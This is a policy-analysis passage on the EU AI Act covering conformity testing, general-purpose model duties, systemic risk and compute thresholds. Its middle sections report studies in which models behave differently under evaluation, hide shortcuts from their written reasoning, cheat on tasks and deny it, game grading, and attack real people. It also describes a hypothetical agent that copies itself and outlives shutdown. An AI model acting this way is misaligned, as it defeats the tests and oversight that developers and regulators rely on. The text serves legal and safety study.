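Guidelines can't extend Article 14 to an agent that its provider has validly kept out of the high-risk class. An agent that installs software on a company's live systems, like the one in Hamburg, can do serious damage. But the Commission can't add general software work to the high-risk list on its own, because such work falls outside the list's eight existing areas.

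Legislators would also have to change the law to stop the Paris company from withholding its documentation, because the exception is in Article 25 itself. They would have to do the same to create a duty to look for foreseeable misuse of systems outside the high-risk class.

One possible amendment would base a few duties on what an agent can do, whatever its stated purpose. An agent able to spend money, delete data or change live software without approval might need a reliable log, limits on its access and a working stop control. These duties would continue to apply when the agent changed tasks, even if it chose one that nobody had expected.

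Rules based on intended purpose let a company work out its duties before it sells anything, and they don't put the same burden on a scheduling tool as on one that decides who gets a job. Rules based on what a system can do would also cover many harmless products, such as an assistant that can spend €20 on train tickets. Legislators could exempt agents with low spending limits or easily reversible actions, but they would then have to decide what counts as reversible, since a company can restore a deleted file from a backup but can't make an applicant forget a rejection email.

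## Why do deception and loss of control fit poorly into the original rules?

A provider can check a high-risk AI system only if the system behaves in tests much as it will with customers. The 2021 proposal relied on this assumption, as product-safety law usually does. The proposal's ban on manipulating people dealt with a different problem.

### What the ban on manipulation covers

The 2021 proposal banned AI systems that used "subliminal techniques" to distort someone's behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm. According to Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, the Commission's examples were an inaudible sound that keeps lorry drivers working longer than is safe, and a talking doll that draws children into dangerous games. They expected the ban to have little practical effect. They argued that harm from manipulation often builds up without any single event serious enough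 to prove, and that few sellers would admit intending to distort anyone's behaviour.

The negotiators rewrote the ban, which is now Article 5(1)(a):

| Condition | 2021 proposal | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Subliminal | Subliminal, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" |
| Distorted behaviour | Must be the aim | Can be the aim or the effect |
| Decision | No separate condition | People must be less able to make an informed decision, and must take one they would not otherwise have taken |
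| Whose behaviour | One person's | A person's or a group's |
| Harm | Physical or psychological | Any significant harm, including financial harm |

According to the preamble, the harm can accumulate over time, and nobody needs to have intended it. These two points answer several of the objections to the draft.

Suppose a bank's chatbot tells a retired customer that a risky fund can't lose money, and he moves his savings into it. The ban could apply, because he would not have moved the money if he had known the truth, and the loss could ruin him. The word "purposefully" in the ban is harder to apply. In its guidelines of February 2025, the Commission said that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from how its developers reward it. On that reading, the ban can apply even if no person planned the manipulation.

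### A model that misleads its developer

Suppose that the model inside the chatbot gives cautious answers in its developer's tests but reckless ones to customers. The developer's staff conclude that it is safe and release it. Article 5(1)(a), read literally, might cover this case too, because the misleading results led people, here the staff, to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and customers may suffer significant harm.

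The ban would still work poorly. It forbids companies to sell or use such a system, so the deceived developer would also be the one breaking the law and risking the Act's highest fine. Because it was deceived, that developer wouldn't have known about the problem and could hardly have obeyed the ban. The Act also generally exempts testing and development before a system reaches the market, which is when developers do many of their safety tests. The wording fits better if the model misleads an outside evaluator, but someone would then have to show that the evaluator's mistaken approval led to the harm.

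AI companies also treat manipulation and loss of control as separate subjects. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers harmful manipulation under misuse, alongside weapons and hacking. Its chapter on loss of control assesses whether the model behaves as intended. Article 5(1)(a) mainly addresses the kind of manipulation that Google classes as misuse.

### Why conformity assessment depends on realistic tests

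The high-risk requirements come closer to addressing the problem. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to perform consistently throughout its life. If the Dublin company's recruitment software ranked applicants accurately in tests but badly afterwards, it would breach that article.

But the company would first have to notice the problem. It carries out the conformity assessment itself, so if the software behaved differently in anything that looked like a test, the company would include the resulting error in the technical file and the declaration of conformity, even though nobody there had lied.

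Regulators have met this problem with cars. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted fitting diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. EU law already banned such "defeat devices", and from 2017 the EU required road tests as well as laboratory tests for new car models.

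The AI Act's high-risk rules include no equivalent ban. They allow providers to test listed systems under real conditions before sale, subject to safeguards, but do not generally require it. Behavior that changes under testing may also be harder to detect in AI than it was in cars. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their test-detecting code on purpose, so investigators could look for it and for the people who had ordered it. A language model can learn during training to react to tests, and there may be no specific code for investigators to find.

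Monitoring after the sale is a partial remedy. The Dublin company could compare the shortlists from its tests with those its customers received, using the data it must collect. If documents and tests don't settle the question, an authority can, under certain conditions, demand the source code. These checks could work well for faults that affect many applicants, but they are much less useful if a fault is rare or does its damage the first time it appears.

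The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has studied how such checks could fail. According to its paper *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, the safety of advanced AI increasingly depends on audits before release, monitoring during use and investigation after incidents. The high-risk rules depend on the same activities, through conformity assessment, human oversight and incident reports. A model that misleads its evaluators could weaken all three at once.

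### How often models recognise a test

Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". In 96% of runs in one AISI test before release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*. This figure does not measure how often that changed the model's behaviour.

Anthropic has tried to measure the link between evaluation awareness and behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the method. An investigator reviewed transcripts of a model's behaviour using tools that read its internal activity, and a judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that evaluation awareness was connected to a concrete choice the model made. Among Claude models, 43% of transcripts reached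 that score for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

Yet Anthropic published little about the direction or size of the effect, as cheema points out. The model may have become more careful when it recognised a test, or its behaviour may have changed only trivially. For a conformity assessment, this missing information matters more than the 43%. Test results remain useful if a model recognises tests but behaves as it otherwise would, as Anthropic's published principles for Claude encourage.

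Some evidence suggests that AI models behave differently when they are observed. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI found that its agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. The evidence on serious misconduct is less clear. In AISI's tests, neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but AISI couldn't rule out that they behaved differently because they recognised the evaluation.

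Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake and excuse bad behaviour because the model treated the situation as unreal. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies produced similar results. The researchers recommend that evaluators count such behaviour as important evidence of a fault, even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

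A provider that follows this advice would avoid dismissing bad results too easily, but it would still not know how much to trust good ones.

### Explanations and documents

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a provider can check that too, but the reasoning can leave things out. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied, by mistake, to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who relied on the written reasoning would have thought the model had improved much more than it had.

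Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. It also reports that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit such behaviour, though in rare cases during training the model tried to game its grading.

Asking a model what it did is not reliable either. AISI tested five advanced models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked. AISI acknowledges that its detection method may have missed some cases.

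The evaluation organisation METR encountered a related problem when it reviewed a developer's written safety case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, widespread misalignment (pursuing goals their developer did not intend) that nobody has noticed. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation, that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

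In October 2026, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026 (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). METR based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Partly because of examples missing from the public version, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

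METR's review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing from the review. A market surveillance authority that reads a provider's technical file is in a similar position, usually with less expertise in advanced models. It can order further checks, but it needs a reason to suspect the file is wrong.

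The problem seems to be growing. In AISI's December technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let people catch a model's bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than they had expected. None of these studies tested recruitment software or a conformity assessment under the Act. They concern the most capable models, which companies increasingly build into other products, including some that the Act lists as high-risk.

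### Harm without a listed use

Loss of control raises difficulties that better testing would not solve. A company might use an AI agent to maintain its ordinary office servers. The agent could copy itself to computers abroad, and the copies could keep running after the company shuts down the original. If they overload networks that hospitals and banks depend on, the people harmed may be patients whose data the agent never handled, in countries where nobody bought it.

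Nathalie Smuha, a law scholar at KU Leuven who had coordinated the Commission's expert group, wrote about harm of this breadth in *Beyond the Individual* (2021). She distinguishes harm to individuals, to groups and to society. Recruitment software biased against women harms the woman it rejects, and if it does this routinely, it harms women as a group. If people stop believing that employers hire on merit, society is harmed too, but no single applicant can sue over that harm.

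Smuha argues that lawmakers often overlook societal harm, and that remedies for individuals don't always prevent it. She was concerned with issues such as democracy and the rule of law rather than runaway agents, but the hospital patient in the server example would find individual rights just as hard to use. She recommends borrowing from environmental law, which protects rivers and air even when there is no particular victim. Her proposals include impact assessments open to public comment, independent monitoring, and access to courts without proof of personal harm, but the high-risk rules contain little of this.

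The original rules also cover harm beyond identifiable people. The high-risk list includes AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity or water, where a failure could affect a whole city. Before adding a use to the list, the Commission must consider how many people it could harm and how reversible the result would be. The drafters therefore considered collective and irreversible harm, but only as reasons to list a particular use. Maintaining ordinary office servers is not a listed use, and this gap comes more from the product-safety idea of intended purpose than from data protection.

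The rules handle rare events poorly even for systems on the list. In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, argues that risk regulation works best for quantifiable problems. A kettle manufacturer can estimate the likelihood and severity of a harm from past failures, but nobody has a record of past losses of control to estimate them from. Kaminski adds that risk regulation tends to focus on fixing a technology so that companies can use it, rather than on whether they should use it at all.

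Testing can't easily supply the missing number. To be 95% confident that a system fails in fewer than one in 10,000 uses, a tester needs about 30,000 independent runs with no failures. If people used the system a million times a day, that rate would still allow up to 100 failures a day. The calculation also assumes that the test runs resemble ordinary use, and evaluation awareness makes that harder to guarantee.

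The Act's remedies, such as disabling or withdrawing a faulty system, work only if the provider can still access it. A high-risk system that kept running after someone used its stop control would breach Article 14, but finding a breach would not shut down any copies still running.

### Was it reasonable to leave these risks out?

EU law already dealt with accidents that may never happen, and legislators could have dealt with loss of control in a similar way, by attaching duties to an AI system's capabilities. Under the Seveso rules, named after the site of a 1976 chemical disaster in Italy, a plant that holds more than a set quantity of a dangerous substance must take measures against a major accident, whatever it uses the substance for. But those rules followed real disasters. By 2021 AI had caused nothing comparable, and legislators could fairly say that loss of control was speculative,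 as many members of the expert group had.

Evidence from 2026 weakens the argument that these risks are speculative. Models recognise when they are being tested and hide the shortcuts they take, and some broke into real companies' systems that year. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) says that rogue AI had become "all too real" after people had once derided it as science fiction.

That is a fair description of the behaviour, but a catastrophe remains hypothetical. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerns the danger that AI speeds up its own development, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Google found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole from its own model. Still, if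 the risk is low mainly because models lack certain abilities, as METR concluded about misalignment, there will be less reason for reassurance as models improve.

Urgent harms gave legislators another reason to focus on risks other than deception and loss of control. In January 2021, three months before the proposal, the Dutch government resigned because officials had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. The tax authority's software had used nationality as a factor in selecting claims to check. Families had lost money and homes, so protecting people from such systems was an obvious priority.

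The argument became sharper in March 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers replied that the letter's hypothetical dangers distracted from harm that AI companies were already causing, such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power. In an experiment reported in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich showed news about AI to 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Warnings about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms such as bias, which gives some reason to doubt that such warnings are a distraction. The experiment tested the public, though, and its result may not apply to legislators, who have limited time and must choose what to negotiate.

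The present harms are still as urgent as they were before 2026, but the new evidence suggests that the two sets of concerns overlap more than the 2023 argument implied. A city council that buys fraud-detection software relies on the provider's tests for bias, just as a safety researcher relies on tests for dangerous behaviour. If the software behaves differently in use than in testing, benefit claimants could be among the first to suffer. This is an inference, because the 2026 studies did not look for discrimination, but it gives rights advocates their own reason to care about evaluation awareness.

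Defenders of the 2021 approach can also argue that the law was meant to adapt. The Commission can propose amendments, and these can pass quickly. The newest ban became law in July 2026, after an outcry that January over large numbers of sexual images of real people made with the chatbot Grok. But the victims could recognise themselves in those images and complain. Loss of control might give no such warning before it did serious damage, and waiting for a first case is a poor strategy if nobody can undo the harm.

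The same amendment postponed the high-risk duties, which at least gives the standards committees more time. They could use the unfinished risk-management standard to make providers compare their test results with logs from real use, as the EU did for cars with its road tests. The comparison would help expose recruitment software that behaves differently in tests. It would not affect the agent on the office servers, because companies need to apply those standards only to high-risk systems.

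## How were general-purpose AI models added to the law?

The AI Act's high-risk rules don't cover the agent on the office servers, but the Act does cover the general-purpose model inside it. The Commission's original proposal had no rules for such models, and negotiators added them between 2021 and 2023. At first they treated general-purpose AI as a problem of companies not getting the information they needed from each other. They began to address what a model might be able to do only in 2023.

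### Drafts before ChatGPT

The 2021 proposal tied the duties for an AI system to its intended purpose, so it was unclear which duties applied to a company selling software with no particular purpose, such as a speech recogniser that other firms could build into many kinds of products. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, took up the question first. Its presidency rotates every six months, and the government holding it drafts the compromise texts.

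In the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), dated 29 November, Slovenia proposed leaving out general-purpose AI systems because they "should not be considered as having an intended purpose". Their makers would have had almost no duties. A company that built such a system into recruitment software would have become the provider and taken on all of a provider's duties, including those about training data it had never seen. Under a recital, the original maker was to cooperate "as appropriate".

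A week later, the Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act*, by two privacy scholars, criticized the draft for excluding all general-purpose systems. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, was also asking the EU to cover them.

France held the presidency next and reversed course. Its draft of 13 May 2022, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), applied several high-risk requirements to any general-purpose system that customers might use for a high-risk purpose. The maker would have had to manage risks, check its data, document the system and make it accurate and secure. Because these systems have no set purpose, the draft defined their "intended purpose" as possible high-risk use.

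A maker could avoid the requirements by excluding high-risk uses in its instructions, but only if it did so in good faith and did not have sufficient reason to expect misuse. If it learned of "statistically significant trends of market misuse", it had to prevent further misuse. The company that sells the office agent could hardly have relied on such an exclusion, because ranking job applicants is an obvious use for the agent.

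France also exempted small and medium-sized companies. The exemption would have spared them paperwork, but a company's size is a poor guide to what its model can do. Mistral AI, a Paris start-up founded in April 2023, had only a few dozen employees at the end of that year and was already releasing some of Europe's most capable models.

The governments softened the French approach before agreeing on a common position on 6 December 2022. The Council's press release, *Council of EU: General Approach on AI Act* (2022), explains that some requirements for high-risk systems would also apply to general-purpose systems, but only after the Commission had consulted the public, studied the likely impact and adopted a further legal act setting out how they would apply. Before the vote, the employers' federation BusinessEurope still said it was "gravely troubled" by the overall direction of the law, which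 it expected to limit the use of AI in Europe.

OpenAI released ChatGPT six days before the Council adopted this position, too late to influence it. General-purpose AI was already on the agenda, and according to Open Future's *The Council adopts common position on the AI Act*, the provisions on it had not changed since a Czech draft of late September. But the governments' examples were functions such as translation and image recognition, and their main worry was that companies building on these systems would lack the information to comply. The provisions did not address whether a system could help someone make a weapon or keep running after its developer tried to stop it.

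### Parliament turns to models

In the Parliament, ChatGPT had a much larger effect. *Lessons from GDPR for AI Policymaking* (Wolff, Lehr and Yoo, 2024) recounts that in February 2023 the two members leading the work, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, reportedly suggested adding "generative AI systems such as ChatGPT" to the high-risk list. Others replied that software that only writes text was "not risky at all". Early that year, Tudorache himself told Reuters that he did not expect the law to deal with generative AI in depth.

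The Parliament dropped the high-risk idea and wrote a separate article for foundation models. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* quotes the definition of a foundation model as one "trained on broad data at scale", designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A fault in one such model could reappear in thousands of products. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that the members justified the separate article by citing the models' "growing importance to many downstream applications and systems".

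The European Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28. Article 28b of that text would have required developers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. It would also have required them to achieve appropriate levels of several properties, including "corrigibility", which safety researchers use to mean how far people can correct a system or shut it down. The article did not define the word, and negotiators later removed it.

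The same text, the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), proposed widening the law's basis in data protection. The Commission had used Article 16 of the treaty only for limits on police use of facial recognition, whereas the Parliament called it an appropriate basis for the whole regulation. A few recitals later, the Parliament stated that one of the law's aims was to address risks from "delegating control to AI systems", especially systems that can change after deployment.

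The European Parliament was the institution that most wanted to present the Act as data-protection law, and it also wrote the first duties for foundation models themselves. This is evidence against the idea that data-protection thinking kept models out of the law.

Campaigners who disagreed about the risks of AI agreed that the law should cover general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute had organised the March 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, which Timnit Gebru had criticised. In April, Gebru and more than 50 other experts and organisations signed a brief from the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, urging the EU not to exempt general-purpose AI. They argued that many harms begin with a developer's choice of training data, which later users cannot undo, and that a standard disclaimer should not free the developer of responsibility.

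AI companies wanted the duties to fall on whoever chose to use a model in a risky way. OpenAI argued in a paper sent to EU officials in September 2022 that its model GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although customers could use it in high-risk ways. *Time* published the paper the following June. More than 150 European executives, from companies including Airbus and Siemens, then signed a letter warning that the Parliament's version of the law would damage Europe's competitiveness.

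### The dispute of autumn 2023

The Parliament, the Council and the Commission negotiate the final wording of EU laws in meetings called trilogues. The first trilogue on the AI Act took place on the day of the Parliament's vote. By October, Spain, which held the Council presidency, was looking for a compromise on general-purpose models.

In a note dated 17 October 2023 (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*), Spain suggested basic transparency duties for all foundation models and further duties for "very capable" ones. It said their abilities go beyond the state of the art and "may not yet be fully understood". Outside experts approved by a new AI Office would attack the models to find weaknesses, and independent auditors would check compliance. Spain also wanted safeguards against "autonomous use" of a system to produce illegal or harmful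 output.

France, Germany and Italy objected in a joint paper that leaked in mid-November. They argued that risk comes from how people use AI, so the law should regulate applications and leave foundation models to "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Developers would publish basic facts about their models and at first face no penalties for breaking a code. Agence Europe's *'AI Act', Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* reported that the three governments still did not support Spain's approach days before the final trilogue.

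The paper's argument fit the Commission's original method, but France's own 2022 draft had put duties on makers of general-purpose systems. Since then, France and Germany had gained AI companies to protect. France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha lobbied against strict rules for models, and Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022.

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, instead wanted the makers of large models to carry more of the regulatory burden. A ten-person company that builds recruitment software on someone else's model can test its own product, but it can't retrain the model to fix a fault.

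Spain's next note, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) of 28 November, offered both sides something. Developers would have binding duties, but they could show compliance by following a code of practice that they had helped to write. The approved outside testers and independent auditors had gone. The negotiators reached a deal late on 8 December and finished the wording in the following weeks, changing several points:

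| Subject | Spain's note of 28 November 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation above which a model counts as highly capable, unless the developer shows otherwise | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| At least 10,000 business users in the EU | Normally enough to class a model as posing systemic risk | One factor the Commission weighs |
| Duty to evaluate the model | All general-purpose models | Only models with systemic risk |
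| Fundamental rights in the definition of systemic risk | Not mentioned | Mentioned |
| General-purpose systems that customers can use directly for a high-risk purpose | The maker must name those uses and meet adapted high-risk requirements | No separate requirements |

The first change made the law considerably stricter. By outside estimates, training OpenAI's GPT-4 had taken somewhat more than 10^25 operations, so the higher threshold would probably have covered no model then on sale. The last change made the law less strict. Spain had planned to explain in a recital that a maker who excluded high-risk uses must also block them by technical means, for example by making the system refuse certain requests. Removing that explanation left the Commission to decide in its guidelines whether a written exclusion is enough.

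The French government held out until February 2024, when all the member states approved the text. Later that month Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which also invested about €15 million in the company. Some members of the Parliament complained that France had defended European independence on behalf of a firm that was negotiating with an American one. The investment was small and Mistral remained a French company, but the episode weakened the argument that lighter rules would mainly help Europe's own developers.

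### From uses to capabilities

*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) describes the final law as a shift from earlier drafts that dealt only with end uses. This is true of the Commission's proposal but less true of the French draft, which already put duties on the original maker. Those duties, however, applied only where a high-risk use was possible. Under the final Act, a model's maker can have duties even if nobody has thought of a use for the model.

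The European Commission explains that the rules for AI systems depend on context, while those for a model apply "regardless of what is or will be its ultimate use". The developer of the model underlying the office agent therefore has the same duties whether the agent is writing software or ranking applicants for the HR manager, even if the ranking request changed the agent's purpose. The Seveso rules similarly apply according to the quantity of a dangerous substance.

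There is no simple measure of what a model can do, so the negotiators used the amount of computation in its training as a substitute. They counted it in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The Commission estimated that training a model with 10^25 operations cost tens of millions of euros. A developer can calculate the amount of computation before training ends, so it can notify the Commission early.

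In its October note, Spain openly acknowledged the weakness of measuring models by their training computation. The measure relied on very recent research that covered only language models, and developers were learning to get more from the same amount of computation. The negotiators responded by letting the Commission change the threshold and designate models trained with less computation if they have an equivalent impact.

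The French, German and Italian objection has some merit. A model trained with enormous computation may be used only to translate hotel reviews, yet its developer would still have to assess large-scale risks. But no list of uses would include an agent copying itself to other computers, because nobody offers that as a service. A law meant to deal with such an event before it happens has to start from what the model can do.

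Wolff and colleagues feared that excitement over ChatGPT would lead to hasty rules that were expensive but did not address the real dangers. The speed of the final talks gives some support to this fear, since negotiators changed the main threshold by a factor of ten at the last stage. They had been discussing general-purpose AI for two years by then, but had spent most of that time on a different problem.

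### Systemic risk, from platforms to models

The negotiators took the term "systemic risk" from the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms. Financial regulators had already used it to mean the danger that trouble in one bank spreads to the rest of the financial system.

The borrowing from the DSA is clear in the notes of 2023. Spain modelled its approved outside testers on the DSA's "trusted flaggers", organisations whose reports of illegal content get priority from platforms. It also suggested a threshold of 45 million users, the number at which the DSA classes a platform as very large. The November note reused the DSA's wording on codes of conduct, including a sentence about "differences in size and capacity between different participants". The EU had already used the name "code of practice" for its 2018 code on disinformation.

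The Act's rules on the most capable models take their central idea from the DSA, in which Papakonstantinou and De Hert saw little of the GDPR. That idea therefore comes from neither data-protection law nor product-safety law, the two older bodies of law on which the Act was based.

Article 34 of the DSA makes very large platforms and search engines assess systemic risks at least once a year. It does not define the term but lists four groups of risk:

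- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, including privacy, data protection and non-discrimination
- harm to public debate, elections and public security
- harm linked to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being

Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a risk is systemic largely because of a platform's reach. For example, a video platform's recommendations might lead teenagers from fitness clips to videos that promote starvation. One such video might do little damage, but the platform shows them to millions of people.

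Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk as specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. A model's wide reach can still make such a risk significant, but so can foreseeable harm to public health, safety or security. A model that helps one person design a dangerous virus could pose a systemic risk even with very few users. A platform's auditors could look for harm in what users have already seen, whereas a model's developer has to look for abilities that perhaps nobody has used yet. Tying the term to capabilities made it much more useful, because loss of control could begin with a single copy of a model.

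Article 34 of the Digital Services Act names particular rights that a platform must consider, while Article 3(65) of the AI Act mentions fundamental rights only in general. Article 3(65) also limits systemic risks to those "specific" to high-impact capabilities, which may exclude more. If a small, cheap model ranks women's CVs below men's as readily as the most advanced one does, a developer could argue that the bias is not specific to those capabilities and that it need not assess it as a systemic risk. Rights groups have reason to worry about this reading, although the Act's preamble suggests otherwise.

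The DSA also has stronger outside checks. Very large platforms must pay for an independent audit every year and give approved researchers access to data. Spain's October note contained comparable checks for models, but negotiators did not keep them as fixed requirements.

The AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA) can apply to the same product, such as a chatbot built into a very large search engine. Spain's November note included a draft recital that presumed a company managing its risks under the DSA also met the corresponding duties of the AI Act, unless significant risks emerged that the DSA did not cover. The final preamble keeps this idea. An assessment of the risk of false election news might count under both laws, but an assessment that considered only what users see would not address a model's ability to copy itself.

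### Recital 110 and its weight

The issue of control over AI entered the final text through Recital 110, which the negotiators had not yet included in the November note's draft on models. The recital states that "international approaches have so far identified the need to pay attention to" a series of risks, starting with intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

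That phrase comes from the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU signed at a summit in Britain on 1 November 2023. Much of the rest of the list, including models "making copies of themselves", follows a code of conduct that the G7 countries had published two days earlier. In 2019 the EU's expert group had cut its discussion of such risks to a paragraph and a footnote. Four years later, negotiators brought the subject back, using wording that governments had agreed outside the EU's legislative process.

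In a 1998 case about cattle breeding, the EU's Court of Justice held that a law's preamble has no binding legal force and cannot justify departing from the law's provisions. But judges do use the recitals in a preamble to interpret unclear terms, and "systemic risk" is unclear enough that they would need to.

Suppose a developer tests whether its model can help with weapons but never checks whether the model can copy itself to other machines. The AI Office could accuse the developer of breaching the binding duty to assess systemic risks, though not of breaching Recital 110 itself. It could cite the recital to show that legislators had this kind of risk in mind. It would be a weak defence to reply that the recital only reports what "international approaches" have identified, because legislators had little reason to include the list of risks unless they wanted developers to consider it.

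The European Commission already reads the recital this way. In explaining the definition of systemic risk, it gives the example of "unintended issues of control over autonomous general-purpose AI models". This goes slightly further than the recital, which mentions autonomy separately, as one of the factors that influence risk. Unlike the recital, Annex XIII is binding, and it requires the Commission to consider autonomy when deciding whether to designate a model.

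Recital 110, in the Act's preamble, does not mention models that mislead the people testing them. Its phrase "alignment with human intent" arguably covers such models, but developers would have to infer from that phrase whether to look for deception.

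## What must providers of the most capable models do?

The Code of Practice addresses deception more directly than Recital 110 does. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to guard against models misleading the people who test them. The chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and the experts who led the drafting assumed that just 5 to 15 companies would need it. Providers of other general-purpose models have lighter duties under a separate article of the Act.

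### Duties for every general-purpose model

CSET (2025), a technology think tank at Georgetown University, puts the lower limit for a general-purpose model at 10^23 training operations, a hundredth of the threshold for systemic risk. Above that limit, a provider normally has four duties under Article 53, according to a law firm's chart, Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024):

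- keep technical documentation of the model, including how the provider trained and tested it, for the AI Office to see on request
- give information about the model to companies that build it into their own products
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training

The first two duties don't apply to free and open-source models unless they pose systemic risk. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

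The second duty addresses the problem that worried national governments in 2021 and 2022. The Paris company that sells the office agent can now find out what the underlying model does well and badly. But the model's developer can fulfil all four duties without testing whether the model can copy itself to another computer.

Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, partly through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack. The article is short and general, so the Code mainly explains what these duties involve in practice.

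### Which models pose systemic risk?

Most models enter this category because of the amount of computation used to train them. The current text of the Act, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or of learning that it will. A company that plans a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations may therefore have to notify the Commission before the run starts.

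The provider can argue that its model is an exception, under the procedure in the European Commission's *Article 52*. For example, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations might turn out weaker than others trained with a tenth as many because its training run went badly. Its developer could send the Commission test results showing this. If the Commission finds the evidence insufficient, the model keeps its classification.

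The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It must apply the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's size, training data, number of users, autonomy and results on capability tests. The Commission writes in its answer about AI agents that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive" in a designation.

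This gives autonomy a legal effect that it lacks in the high-risk rules. If a model can work alone for days, its provider could acquire duties for that reason, even if it sells the model for writing office software. But the Commission has to choose to designate the model. A provider that disagrees with the designation can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

### Estimating the training computation

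A developer can estimate the computation from the size of the model and the amount of training data. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives a simple formula:

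operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters in its largest version, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is almost four times the threshold. With the same amount of text, a model with about 107 billion parameters would just reach it.

For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, the formula should count only the parameters used for each token. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion per token. Moonshot trained it on about 15.5 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 3 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the threshold. Kimi K2 was nevertheless much better at programming than Llama 3.1, which the law presumes to have high-impact capabilities. Because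 Kimi K2 falls below the threshold, the Commission would have to designate it.

### What the threshold misses

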